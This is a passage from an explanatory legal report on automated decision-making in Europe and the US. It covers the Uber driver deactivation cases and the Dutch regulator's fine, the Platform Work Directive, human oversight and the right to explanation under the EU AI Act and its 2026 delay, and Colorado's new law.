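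The AP inadvertently gives this criticism some support. It tells organisations that clear explanations can reduce unnecessary objections, because people can better judge whether their application has a chance. This is a benefit when the objections would have failed. But a company saves the same effort when a persuasive letter discourages someone who would have won, and it cannot tell from its own records which of these happened.

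The reply is the CJEU's own argument that people cannot effectively contest what they do not understand. The AP's draft describes a Finnish man whose application for a loan was rejected by software. He asked for an explanation and learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman, or if his mother tongue had been Swedish. Without that information he would have had little reason to suspect discrimination, and a reviewer applying the same criteria would have refused him again. His case also started a wider debate about credit scoring, and that debate benefits people who never ask for an explanation.

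Both arguments can be right, because they concern different explanations. The Finnish man learned something he could object to, whereas CK received a phrase about equal weighting that could only have reassured her. Experiments could measure how often explanations lead people to challenge decisions and how often they discourage them. Many people also do not know they can challenge a decision. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents that the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five were unaware of their right to human intervention.

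### Explanation and review in consumer credit

Article 18 of the EU's Consumer Credit Directive now combines the two remedies for consumer loans by including both an explanation and a review in the borrower's right to human intervention. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. It is part of a procedure that can change the result, which partly addresses the concern about letters that merely pacify people.

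The lender must also tell a refused applicant, without being asked, that it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision. If it refused her because of an entry in a credit database, it must name the database and the kinds of data it considered. These duties resemble the two American notices, but here someone at the bank must then also look at Ana's permanent contract. The directive doesn't entitle her to the loan, and a reviewer can apply the neighbourhood rule again.

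The new right does not require a solely automated decision, so it should also help people in the position of the Austrian mail-order customer, if they ask for credit that the directive covers. They can turn to the company that refused them without first proving how much the score counted. But that company, like OQ's bank, may have bought the score from an agency and know little about how the agency calculated it. The directive would not have helped CK, since an ordinary mobile phone subscription is a continuing service and not a loan.

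## Uber's deactivated drivers and the test for real human involvement

Uber, the ride-hailing company, uses software to look for signs of driver fraud and track drivers' customer ratings. When it deactivates an account, the driver immediately loses the income from rides booked through the app. Since 2020, drivers from Britain, Portugal and France have fought deactivations in the Dutch courts and through data protection authorities. Their cases deal with how an outsider can tell whether a company's staff really made a decision or only confirmed what the software had found, a question the SCHUFA ruling left open.

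### Two rulings in early 2021

The Amsterdam District Court ruled on deactivated drivers twice within three weeks and reached opposite results. In the first judgment, dated 24 February 2021 according to the Dutch law blog Zwenneblog (2022), the court declared that Uber had removed drivers by solely automated decisions. It annulled those decisions and gave Uber a week to restore the accounts, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021).

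Uber had not appeared in court. In ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021), the company said it had not known about the case and called the judgment "automatic and not considered". The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said bailiffs had served the summons at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. Either way, a default judgment is poor evidence of how Uber made its decisions, because no one had examined its procedures.

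Uber did defend itself in a separate case brought by four drivers, and the court ruled on 11 March. The company said that its software only flagged possible fraud and that its Operational Risk team made the decision. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a case summary from a labour-rights foundation, reports that two employees had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. The drivers did not contest this description of the process. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains that Dutch civil courts treat uncontested statements as proven. The court therefore found no solely automated decision, and it also rejected the drivers' claim to an explanation of the software. Two of the four did win access to the personal data behind the decision, because Uber had never specified what they were supposed to have done.

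The drivers had little way to offer evidence about the work of an office they had never dealt with. According to Pitane Blue, a Dutch transport news site, their unions objected that the ruling put too much of the burden of proof on workers.

Requiring two people to agree also protects drivers less than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer misses one false accusation in five. If both study the file independently, only one false accusation in 25 gets past them, but if the second reviewer simply trusts the first, one in five still does.

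Drivers for Ola, a company with a similar app, did better in court that March. Ola's software fined drivers for rides it judged invalid, without anyone at Ola taking part. The court ordered Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision, so that drivers could check whether it was correct and lawful. As far as Gellert and colleagues knew, no court in Europe had ordered such an explanation under the GDPR before. They considered it equally clear that Uber's decisions were not fully automated, because a whole team had made them.

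### What the appeal court wanted to see

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the March ruling for three of the four drivers. *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, sets out Uber's defence in more detail. A program called ERAF checked for fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of the risk team then decided, and internal protocols required them to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information.

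Uber said its team in Kraków, Poland, had investigated each case by hand, but the judges held that it had not shown this to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Their criticisms were all about missing evidence. The middle column of this table gives examples of records that could have filled each gap.

| What a real review requires | A record that could show it | What Uber gave the court |
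|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who can judge the evidence | Job requirements and training | Nothing clear about their qualifications or knowledge |
| A look beyond the software's signal | Notes on each file | Protocols requiring it, but no account of how staff influenced these decisions |
| A chance for the driver to respond | Messages or interview notes | An interview with one of the four drivers |
| Power to reject the signal, and use of it | The number of drivers cleared | No examples or figures of cases settled after talking to the driver |

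Uber said it had interviewed the fourth driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this. The court found the interview enough to make real human intervention plausible, so the driver lost.

An interview is useful evidence of human involvement because it leaves a record and lets the driver supply facts that the software lacks, such as a closed road that explains a detour. But it is not conclusive, because an employee can listen and then confirm the software's signal anyway, just as the bank officer with two minutes per file can add a signature.

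Counting how often reviewers clear a driver is also less informative than it looks. Suppose the team reviews 1,000 signals in a year and clears 20 drivers. Careful reviewers would produce these figures if the software was nearly always right, and so might careless reviewers if it was often wrong. An auditor could tell the difference by adding 50 files of drivers known to be innocent. Careful staff would clear most of the 50, while staff who follow the software would confirm nearly all of the accusations. (These figures are invented too.)

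### Who has to prove it

The App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which supported the drivers, later wrote that the court had found the review to be "nothing more than a symbolic act". The judges held only that Uber had not proved its reviewers played a real part. Some reviewers may have worked carefully, and Uber may have presented its evidence badly. In TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*, Uber maintained that it had "robust processes" with meaningful human review, and stressed that the rulings concerned only a few British drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

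There is a good case for making the company prove that human involvement was real. It employs the reviewers and holds the files, and the GDPR makes organisations responsible for demonstrating that they comply. A company with honest reviewers and poor records could then lose, but that seems acceptable when someone's livelihood is at stake, especially as a reviewer who notes why they rejected a driver's defence has already written most of an explanation.

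The burden of proof is not the same everywhere, though, as the Austrian mail-order case showed. If the Amsterdam judges had expected the drivers to prove what happened in Kraków, the drivers would probably have lost again.

### A right to reasons that depends on the reviewer

The same test determined whether a driver was entitled to an explanation, because the appeal court held that Article 15 requires one only for solely automated decisions. The fourth driver therefore lost on that point too, although software had raised the suspicion in the same way.

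In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the judgments, Metikoš (2023) criticises this narrow reading. The GDPR requires information about automated decision-making "at least in those cases" where Article 22 applies, which can also mean that it may be owed in other cases. In 2020, Austria's data protection authority granted an explanation of a decision that was not solely automated. Metikoš prefers the Austrian view because software can play a crucial part even when a human makes the final decision, and the person affected still has an interest in knowing how it works.

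On the narrow reading, a company can avoid both the ban and the duty to explain by adding a real reviewer. The reviewer may improve the decision, but the driver may find it harder to challenge if it is still wrong. The Dutch parents whose files went to an official would have faced the same difficulty.

The court required Uber to tell the three successful drivers which factors it had considered and their respective weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for them to understand the reasons. The judges rejected Uber's trade secrecy claim because withholding everything was neither necessary nor proportionate. They ruled almost two years before the EU Court of Justice decided the Dun & Bradstreet case.

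### €4,000 a day

Uber did not provide what the court had ordered. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber owed two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal, €584,000 in penalties. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, the amount was rising by €4,000 a day with no upper limit, making the total equal to 146 days of delay.

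Uber had sent the drivers more information about the human review, which the appeal court had already found inadequate, but nothing about the automated part. It again argued that people had made the decisions. The judge, R.A. Dudok van Heel, thought it possible that Uber was "deliberately trying to withhold certain information" to protect its business model, and refused to cap the penalties. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* reproduces a news report in which Uber again cited trade secrets and said human teams had reviewed the cases.

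By then at least two and a half years had passed since Uber deactivated the drivers. Still, Uber owed the two drivers more money for each day they waited, whereas CK in Austria had a judgment that the city of Vienna would not enforce. But a large company may find it cheaper to pay €4,000 a day, or about €1.5 million a year, than to reveal how it detects fraud.

### Fares and the allocation of rides

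The appeal court gave two other judgments on the same day, one about Uber's systems for setting fares and matching drivers with passengers, and one about Ola. In 2021 the lower court had found that the drivers had not shown a significant effect on them from Uber's matching system. The appeal judges ordered Uber to explain how it set fares and allocated work, and noted that the pricing system makes "successive decisions, each with financial consequences".

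Their reasoning makes sense for small amounts that add up. A fare that is €1 too low hardly matters, but a driver who is underpaid by that much on 15 rides a day, 220 days a year, loses €3,300 (again, invented figures). Human review is a poor remedy for this, since nobody can reconsider 3,300 fares one by one. An explanation of the pricing rule would be more useful, because drivers could compare it with their own trip records and challenge all the fares together.

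WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has taken up this point in a collective action. It asks the court to stop Uber from automatically setting pay and allocating rides, and to award compensation (*Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons). The action covers people who have driven for Uber in any of seven countries, including Britain, since December 2020. Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48% of drivers in its Dutch data ended up earning less per hour, and that these drivers lost an average of €7,508 a year. The estimate is preliminary, and Uber will be able to challenge it.

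### The fine of €824,990,000

The case that led to the fine began in June 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* puts the number of drivers at 171. The Dutch authority (AP) led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It opened the investigation in April 2021, according to A&L Goodbody's *290m fine imposed on Uber by Dutch data protection watchdog*.

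The AP signed its decision on 17 August 2026 and made it public four days later. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber had broken the ban on solely automated decisions in three situations:

- the software temporarily blocked drivers it suspected of fraud;
- it temporarily blocked drivers with low customer ratings;
- it permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers. The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. The AP says Uber has since stopped both violations.

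The appeal court had to decide whether a team that looked at the files had a real influence, whereas the AP concluded that nobody had looked before Uber blocked the accounts. The fine is therefore strong evidence that regulators will punish a missing review, but little evidence of how thorough a review has to be.

Uber disputes part of this. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, the company says it never automated permanent deactivations. It says suspensions over suspected fraud were usually brief, that a person reviewed any permanent deactivation that followed, and that drivers could dispute a suspension. The software suspended drivers for suspected fraud such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not intend to complete.

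Uber's argument for blocking drivers before human review is strongest for fraud. If a driver is overcharging passengers, waiting a day for a reviewer means another day of inflated fares. A short block does limited harm if someone checks it quickly, although a driver who turns out to be innocent still loses income. The argument is much weaker for ratings, which build up over many rides, so an employee can review a low average before Uber closes the account.

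Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It counts 126 people in Europe whom it deactivated for low ratings in 2021. The fine works out to about €6.5 million for each of them, but that figure is misleading because the count covers only one year and leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. PPC Land notes that the AP has not published its own total, so outsiders cannot tell how much larger the real number is.

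The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, which for Uber would be €1.78 billion. The fine is 1.85% of turnover, just under half the maximum. It is the second largest under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion fine that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023.

Uber has appealed, and there was no final judgment as of 8 October 2026. It is also contesting two earlier fines that arose from the French complaint: €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for sending their data to the United States. According to an analysis cited by PPC Land, companies had overturned or were still challenging nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026.

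The Commission's proposed wording for the contract exception in Article 22 could help Uber, which has a contract with each driver. But Uber would still have to show that deactivating drivers was necessary for the contract, inform them properly and give them access to a person afterwards.

### Why the drivers acted together

The fine came more than six years after the first French complaint. The money goes to the state, so drivers who want compensation need a separate claim. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that helped the French drivers request their data, told Reuters it was preparing one.

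Few drivers could pursue such a case alone. The legal costs would soon exceed what most of them had lost, and one person's records cannot show whether a deactivation was an accident or the normal procedure. A complaint from 171 people reveals a pattern, and the regulator can then demand internal documents that drivers cannot get. The British cases also depended on the ADCU and Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps workers obtain their data.

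Uber and Ola argued in 2021 that drivers were abusing their rights by using personal data to strengthen their position in collective bargaining. The court rejected this, as Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports. Organisations could make this argument again if the EU makes it easier for them to refuse "abusive" access requests.

Collective action also has limits, because it suits a practice that affected many people in the same way. A driver with an innocent explanation for one detour still needs someone to listen to it, preferably within days.

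### The Dutch guidance and the people who never complain

In July 2025 the AP published guidance on how organisations can make human intervention meaningful. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), a Dutch government summary, says the guidance offers examples and questions on people, technology, design, process and governance. In its consultation draft, the AP wanted reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use that authority when warranted.

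Uber's case shows why an organisation needs all of these, since a qualified reviewer with full authority is of little use if the screen shows only a fraud score. Under "people", Uber could ask whether the staff in Kraków knew enough to recognise fraud. Technology and design would cover whether their screens showed the whole trip or just a warning. Process would cover whether they heard the driver before the account was closed, and governance would cover whether a manager ever checked how they reached their decisions.

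The guidance is useful in practice because an organisation that can answer its questions will also have much of the evidence that Uber lacked. It does not create new duties, and following it will not automatically persuade a court.

The right to human review cannot help people who don't know they can ask for it, and the AP's survey found that many don't. Better publicity would reach some of them, but even a driver who knows about the right has no reason to think that software made the decision if the message says only that "we" have closed your account.

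Similarly, job applicants can rarely tell from a rejection whether anyone read their application. Recruitment is the subject of the European Data Protection Board's enforcement action for 2027. Regulators can ask employers how many applications their software rejected and what the recruiters saw, without waiting for an applicant to suspect anything.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU also passed the Platform Work Directive in 2024 for people who work through apps. Its rules on automated systems cover both employees and the self-employed, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

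Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This includes temporary suspensions, so a platform can't defend an automatic block by saying it was brief or that someone looked at it later. Platforms must also evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. The staff who do this need the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for overriding it. That protection would have mattered in the Polish job centres where managers discouraged or banned overrides.

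Article 11 gives workers an explanation of any decision that software takes or supports, and a contact person to discuss it with. If the platform suspends an account or refuses payment, it must also give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can then ask for a review and must receive a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation.

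| | GDPR | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Can software alone suspend an account? | Only under one of three exceptions | No |
| Which decisions must the company explain? | Solely automated ones, on the Amsterdam court's reading | Any that software takes or supports |
| When does a suspended worker get reasons? | Normally within a month of asking | By the day the suspension starts, in writing |
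| How soon must the company answer a request for review? | Normally within a month | Within two weeks |

The directive removes the worst consequence of the Amsterdam ruling, because a driver no longer loses the right to an explanation when a real person takes part in the decision. The fourth driver would have had that right under the directive.

It does not settle what counts as a human decision. A platform could again employ a team that confirms the software's signals, and drivers would again have to find out what the team does. They would be better placed to do so, because written reasons that merely repeat the signal would suggest that nobody had thought about the case.

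Article 11 of the directive also excludes workers who count as "business users" under a separate EU regulation on online platforms, which may include some self-employed drivers. The directive does not apply in Britain, where most of the drivers in the Amsterdam cases worked. In member states that missed the deadline for putting the directive into national law, drivers generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company such as Uber, and have to rely on the GDPR until the national law is in place.

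## Human oversight and explanation in the EU AI Act

The judges in the Uber cases looked at human involvement after the drivers had lost their accounts. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to plan for human oversight while they are still building the software. It also gives people a right to an explanation, even in many cases where a human made the final decision, but no right to have anyone reconsider that decision. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of the duties that would make the right to an explanation easy to use, but not the right itself.

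### Builders and deployers

The strictest duties in the Act apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Some are parts of products such as lifts or toys. Others stand alone, and Annex III lists them by use. They include software for selecting job applicants, admitting students, scoring borrowers, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who receives public benefits or has to repay them.

Article 14 requires the provider, the company that builds a high-risk system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The deployer must also inform people when the system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 lets an affected person ask the deployer for an explanation.

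Suppose an employer buys a program that ranks job applicants. The builder could include a button that moves an applicant up the list, and the employer would have to find a recruiter who knows when to press it and authorize her to do so.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five abilities. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the builder must enable overseers to:

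- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, particularly when the system makes recommendations for human decisions;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A person can be aware of automation bias without being able to resist it. Experiments have tested whether people assigned to oversee a system do correct it. A builder might argue that a warning on the screen is enough. The builder can also leave some measures to the deployer. For example, instead of programming the ranking tool to hide each score until the recruiter has read the application, it could recommend in the manual that she read the application first.

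Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, if EU or national lawmakers consider this check disproportionate, they can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

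### Why oversight gives no right to a review

Apart from this check on biometric matches, Article 14 does not require a person to examine each result. The Research Institute's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses commissioned by Austria's social affairs ministry, interprets the article as requiring only general supervision of the system. An employer that rejects 5,000 applicants a year could have its overseer monitor overall rejection rates and read a sample of 100 files. If the software wrongly rejects an applicant whose file is not in the sample, Article 14 gives her no way to ask the overseer to review it.

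This follows from the AI Act's origin as a product safety law. *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for the same ministry, describes a dispute over whether the Act should remain purely a product safety law or also give individuals strong rights. Neither the Commission's draft nor the position of the member states' governments contained a right to an explanation. The European Parliament added one in June 2023. Wendehorst and Dorffner call it the only right in the Act that belongs to affected people in the strict sense.

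Anyone who wants a human to reconsider a decision needs to rely on a law other than the AI Act, such as Article 22 of the GDPR or the directives on consumer credit and platform work.

### Which decisions Article 86 covers

The European Commission's *Article 86* sets several conditions for the right to an explanation. The deployer must have based the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The last condition depends on her own view, although the Research Institute expects her to say how the decision affects her unless this is obvious. The Institute does not think that someone whose loan application succeeds can demand an explanation.

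The system must also count as AI, which the Act defines as software that infers from its input how to generate its output. Robodebt's division by 26 would probably not qualify, although the line between AI and simple algorithms is unclear. The Dutch childcare benefits model probably would, because it used a self-learning algorithm. Under Article 86, a parent could have asked what part the model played in a decision to stop her payments, even though an official had examined her file. A truthful answer would have included the fact that the model assigned points to applicants who were not Dutch citizens.

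Lawyers can disagree about how much a decision must depend on the AI system for Article 86 to apply. Recital 171 refers to decisions that rest mainly on the system's output, which would exclude many cases where a person weighed the output against other evidence. Wendehorst and Dorffner prefer a wider reading that includes any use of the system that could by its nature substantially influence the result. They argue that lawmakers deliberately made Article 86 broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, and that it would add nothing if it covered only the same decisions. The argument is good, but Wendehorst is an interested party because her earlier proposals for the ministry helped bring about Article 86.

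### A rejected job applicant

Marta is one of 120 applicants for a job, and the employer's software ranks her 31st. The recruiter reads all the applications and interviews 20 people, of whom 14 come from the software's top 20 and six from further down. She hesitates between Marta and a similar candidate in 18th place, and the ranking tips the balance against Marta. (The case is invented.)

The recruiter's six departures from the ranking suggest that she made a real decision, so Article 22 probably does not apply. On the Amsterdam appeal court's reading in the Uber case, Marta then has no right under the GDPR to an explanation of the software either. But the ranking did influence the result, so on the wider reading she can use Article 86. The two laws would apply differently if the recruiter had worked in another way:

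| How the employer used the ranking | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The software rejected everyone outside the top 20 | Applies | Adds little, because the GDPR already requires an explanation |
| The recruiter almost always followed the ranking | Probably applies, after the SCHUFA ruling | Adds little, for the same reason |
| The recruiter read every file and gave the ranking real weight | Probably does not apply | Probably applies, on the wider reading |
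| The recruiter chose first and looked at the ranking afterwards | Does not apply | Does not apply |

Marta is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Research Institute takes the system's role to include what the software did, how much it contributed (low, medium or high would be enough), whether a person could correct it and whether anyone did. It takes the main elements of the decision to include the main reasons, the data about Marta, the weight of each criterion and the most important consequences for her. The employer would also have to describe roughly how the algorithm works, but not disclose its code.

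A useful reply might say: "Our software ranked you 31st of 120, mainly because of a two-year gap in your work history. Our recruiter read your application and could depart from the ranking, as she did for six other people. She preferred a similar candidate with a higher rank." If the software misread a date and there was no gap, Marta can point this out. If she spent those two years caring for a baby, she may have grounds for a discrimination claim. But Article 86 does not oblige the employer to reopen the decision in either case.

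### Exceptions and overlap with other laws

The right to an explanation in Article 86 is subject to exceptions in EU or national law. The Research Institute mentions trade secrets as a possible reason to limit an explanation, but says companies must not use them to withhold all information.

The article also applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Radtke argues in *Right to explanation*, a blog post on the two laws, that this clause gives Article 86 little additional effect. Since the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, the GDPR already requires an explanation of the procedure and result, so Radtke thinks Article 86 mainly adds an explanation of the AI system's role. This argument is convincing for decisions made by software alone but less convincing for Marta's case, because Radtke treats the two rights as having almost the same scope and does not discuss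 recruiters who really take part in the decision.

The Research Institute more cautiously describes Article 86 as filling a gap left by the GDPR's right of access. It could help people whose own data the system did not process, and possibly companies, neither of whom can use that right. The Institute advises deployers to answer under both laws if a request does not specify one, until the EU Court of Justice clarifies how the laws overlap.

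The Platform Work Directive and the Consumer Credit Directive narrow the gap further. Article 86 therefore matters most for decisions that neither directive covers, such as those about ordinary jobs, school places, public benefits, mortgages and life insurance.

### When a builder says its system is not high-risk

Article 6(3) exempts a system listed in Annex III from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. A builder can argue, for example, that the system only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, or prepares for a human assessment. But a listed system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

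A program that converts CVs to the same format should pass this test. The builder of Marta's ranking tool would struggle to show that it passes, because evaluating applicants' suitability is profiling. A program that only flags CVs which do not mention a driving licence is a harder case. The builder may call this preparation, but the flag determines the outcome if the employer rejects every flagged applicant without reading further.

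If the exemption applies, the deployer owes neither the notice under Article 26 nor the explanation under Article 86. Wendehorst and Dorffner acknowledge that companies could undermine the right simply by asserting that a system played a minor part. They suggest that a system validly exempted by its builder falls outside Article 86, but that an employer that buys a high-risk system cannot avoid explaining its decisions by claiming to have used it only for minor tasks.

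Marta has little chance of testing the builder's claim herself. The builder must document its assessment before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. National authorities can ask to see the assessment. The 2026 amendments kept these duties but removed two items from the database entry. Companies also had little settled guidance on which systems count as high-risk. In August, Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, was still referring to a draft of the Commission's guidelines on classifying them.

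### What the Digital Omnibus moved

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them, in the same package as its changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, lawmakers separated the AI amendments from the rest to pass them before 2 August. The resulting law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July.

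*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the rules on classifying systems and the duties of builders and deployers. These now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems in products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, makes no exception for that chapter, so the general date of 2 August 2026 still applies to it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* also stresses that the general date did not change.

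| | Who must act | Start date for stand-alone systems |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14: design for oversight | Builder | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26: competent staff and notices | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 86: explanation on request | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

So Article 86 already applies without the other two. But an employer has two serious arguments for refusing Marta's request.

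The first argument is that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the rule that classifies systems does not apply until December 2027. Marta could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers postponed only three specific sections.

The second argument is harder to answer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new start date "only if, as from that date, those systems are subject to significant changes". Every ranking tool in use today was on the market before that date, in December 2027, so a literal reading would leave Article 86 with almost nothing to apply to for now. Marta's best answer is that the rule has a different purpose. Its recital is about giving builders time and letting them keep selling unchanged designs, and an employer can explain a decision without redesigning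 anything. A court could accept that, but the wording favours the employer.

The rule for older systems will still apply after 2027. A builder that sells the first copy of a ranking tool in November 2027 can sell more copies of the same model in 2030 without meeting the high-risk requirements, provided the design has not changed significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

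### If the employer refuses

The Act sets no deadline for an explanation. The Research Institute recommends adopting the GDPR's one-month limit, with more time for complex systems. If the employer refuses or doesn't answer, Marta can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products comply with EU rules. Wendehorst and Dorffner doubt that this complaint counts as a remedy.

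The threat of a fine is also weaker for breaches of Article 86 than for other breaches. Once Article 26 applies, an employer that fails to tell applicants about the software could face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Research Institute points out that the Act sets no such direct penalty for breaching Article 86. Member states must set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so national law can fill this gap, but the penalties may differ between countries.

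The Commission's AI Office has wider powers over a small number of companies. It supervises AI systems built by the same company or corporate group that made the underlying general-purpose model, as well as those built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, it can impose fines for breaking any applicable provision, which would include Article 86. But it supervises a deployer only if the deployer built the system or belongs to the same corporate group as the builder. If Marta's employer bought its ranking tool from a company outside its corporate group, the employer remains under national supervision.

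Marta could also sue. Wendehorst and Dorffner think the main damage from a missing explanation would be a reduced chance of challenging the decision. To win compensation, she might therefore have to show that she could have brought a good discrimination claim if she had known about the gap in her work history. Consumer organisations can bring collective actions over breaches of the Act, but these are more likely to help borrowers and insurance customers than job applicants.

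An equality body may be more useful to her. Under the amended Article 77, authorities that enforce anti-discrimination laws can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the builder or deployer if necessary. They could then check whether the software marks down everyone with a career gap for childcare. For now, Marta would do well to ask for a copy of her data under the GDPR at the same time. Even if the employer doesn't owe her an explanation of the software, that request could reveal her score and rank.

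### The case for and against the delay

Lawmakers said they postponed the rules because the technical standards that tell builders how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise compliance. They said starting anyway would have raised costs and might have led companies in different countries to follow different interpretations. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission says the new sequence helps ensure that standards and other support are ready before the rules apply.

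This is a good reason to delay Article 14, because a builder that guesses wrongly about what effective oversight requires may have to redesign its product. It is a weaker reason to delay the notices under Article 26, since an employer needs no technical standard to tell applicants that software will rank them. Yet the Omnibus postponed both by 16 months. Until the notices are required, Marta may have a right to an explanation without knowing that software was involved. Wendehorst and Dorffner suggest that a company should have to give some account of how it decided if there are objective signs that it used a high-risk system, such as the system's common use in the industry. No article of the Act says this, so Marta would have to persuade a court.

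The employer may also struggle to answer Marta, because the postponed sections contain the builder's duties to make the system understandable to the people who use it. If the builder hasn't explained the system, a recruiter can tell her that the software ranked her 31st, but perhaps not why.

The Omnibus also weakened a training duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to help staff develop it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Lawmakers considered the old duty unsuitable for some companies and burdensome for smaller ones. Until December 2027, the weaker duty is the Act's main requirement for training the recruiter who uses the ranking.

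## Colorado's and California's rules for 2027

From 1 January 2027, people in Colorado can ask for a person to reconsider a decision against them about a job, home or loan if software helped make it. The EU's AI Act does not offer this. The business has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". California's regulations on automated decisions start on the same day. They let people opt out of having software make certain decisions or appeal to a person afterwards, but they apply only if no human had a real part in the decision.

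### What Colorado gave up

Colorado's first law, the AI Act of 2024, never took effect. It would have required companies that build or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, for example when software unlawfully disadvantages people because of their race, sex or age. It would also have required risk management programmes, yearly impact assessments and reports of discrimination to the state's attorney general, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Critics said these duties would stifle innovation. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which the law firm Davis Polk calls "decidedly narrower". The new law drops all of these duties.

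The old duties would have applied whether or not anyone complained. If a Colorado lender's software marks Ana down for her neighbours' defaults, an impact assessment might have caught the rule before she applied. Under the new law, nobody has to look for such a rule in advance. Ana can still sue under the state's existing discrimination laws, but she would first have to suspect discrimination. SB 26-189 confirms that both the builder and the deployer can be liable, divides the fault between them, and voids contracts in which one agrees to cover the other's liability for discrimination.

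### When software "materially influences" a decision

The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, although many insurers and health care organisations are largely exempt. Software "materially influences" such a decision if its output meets two conditions:

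- it is more than a trivial factor in the decision;
- it affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending, or by otherwise meaningfully changing how the business decides.

Colorado's law is much wider than Article 22 of the GDPR. Marta's recruiter read every application and used the ranking only to choose between two similar candidates, but the ranking changed the result, so the law would cover Marta. It does not cover clerical uses, tools that only summarise or organise information for a person, or ordinary spreadsheets that a person has to analyse. It also excludes technology used for fraud prevention, so it might not cover software like the fraud checks that blocked Uber's drivers.

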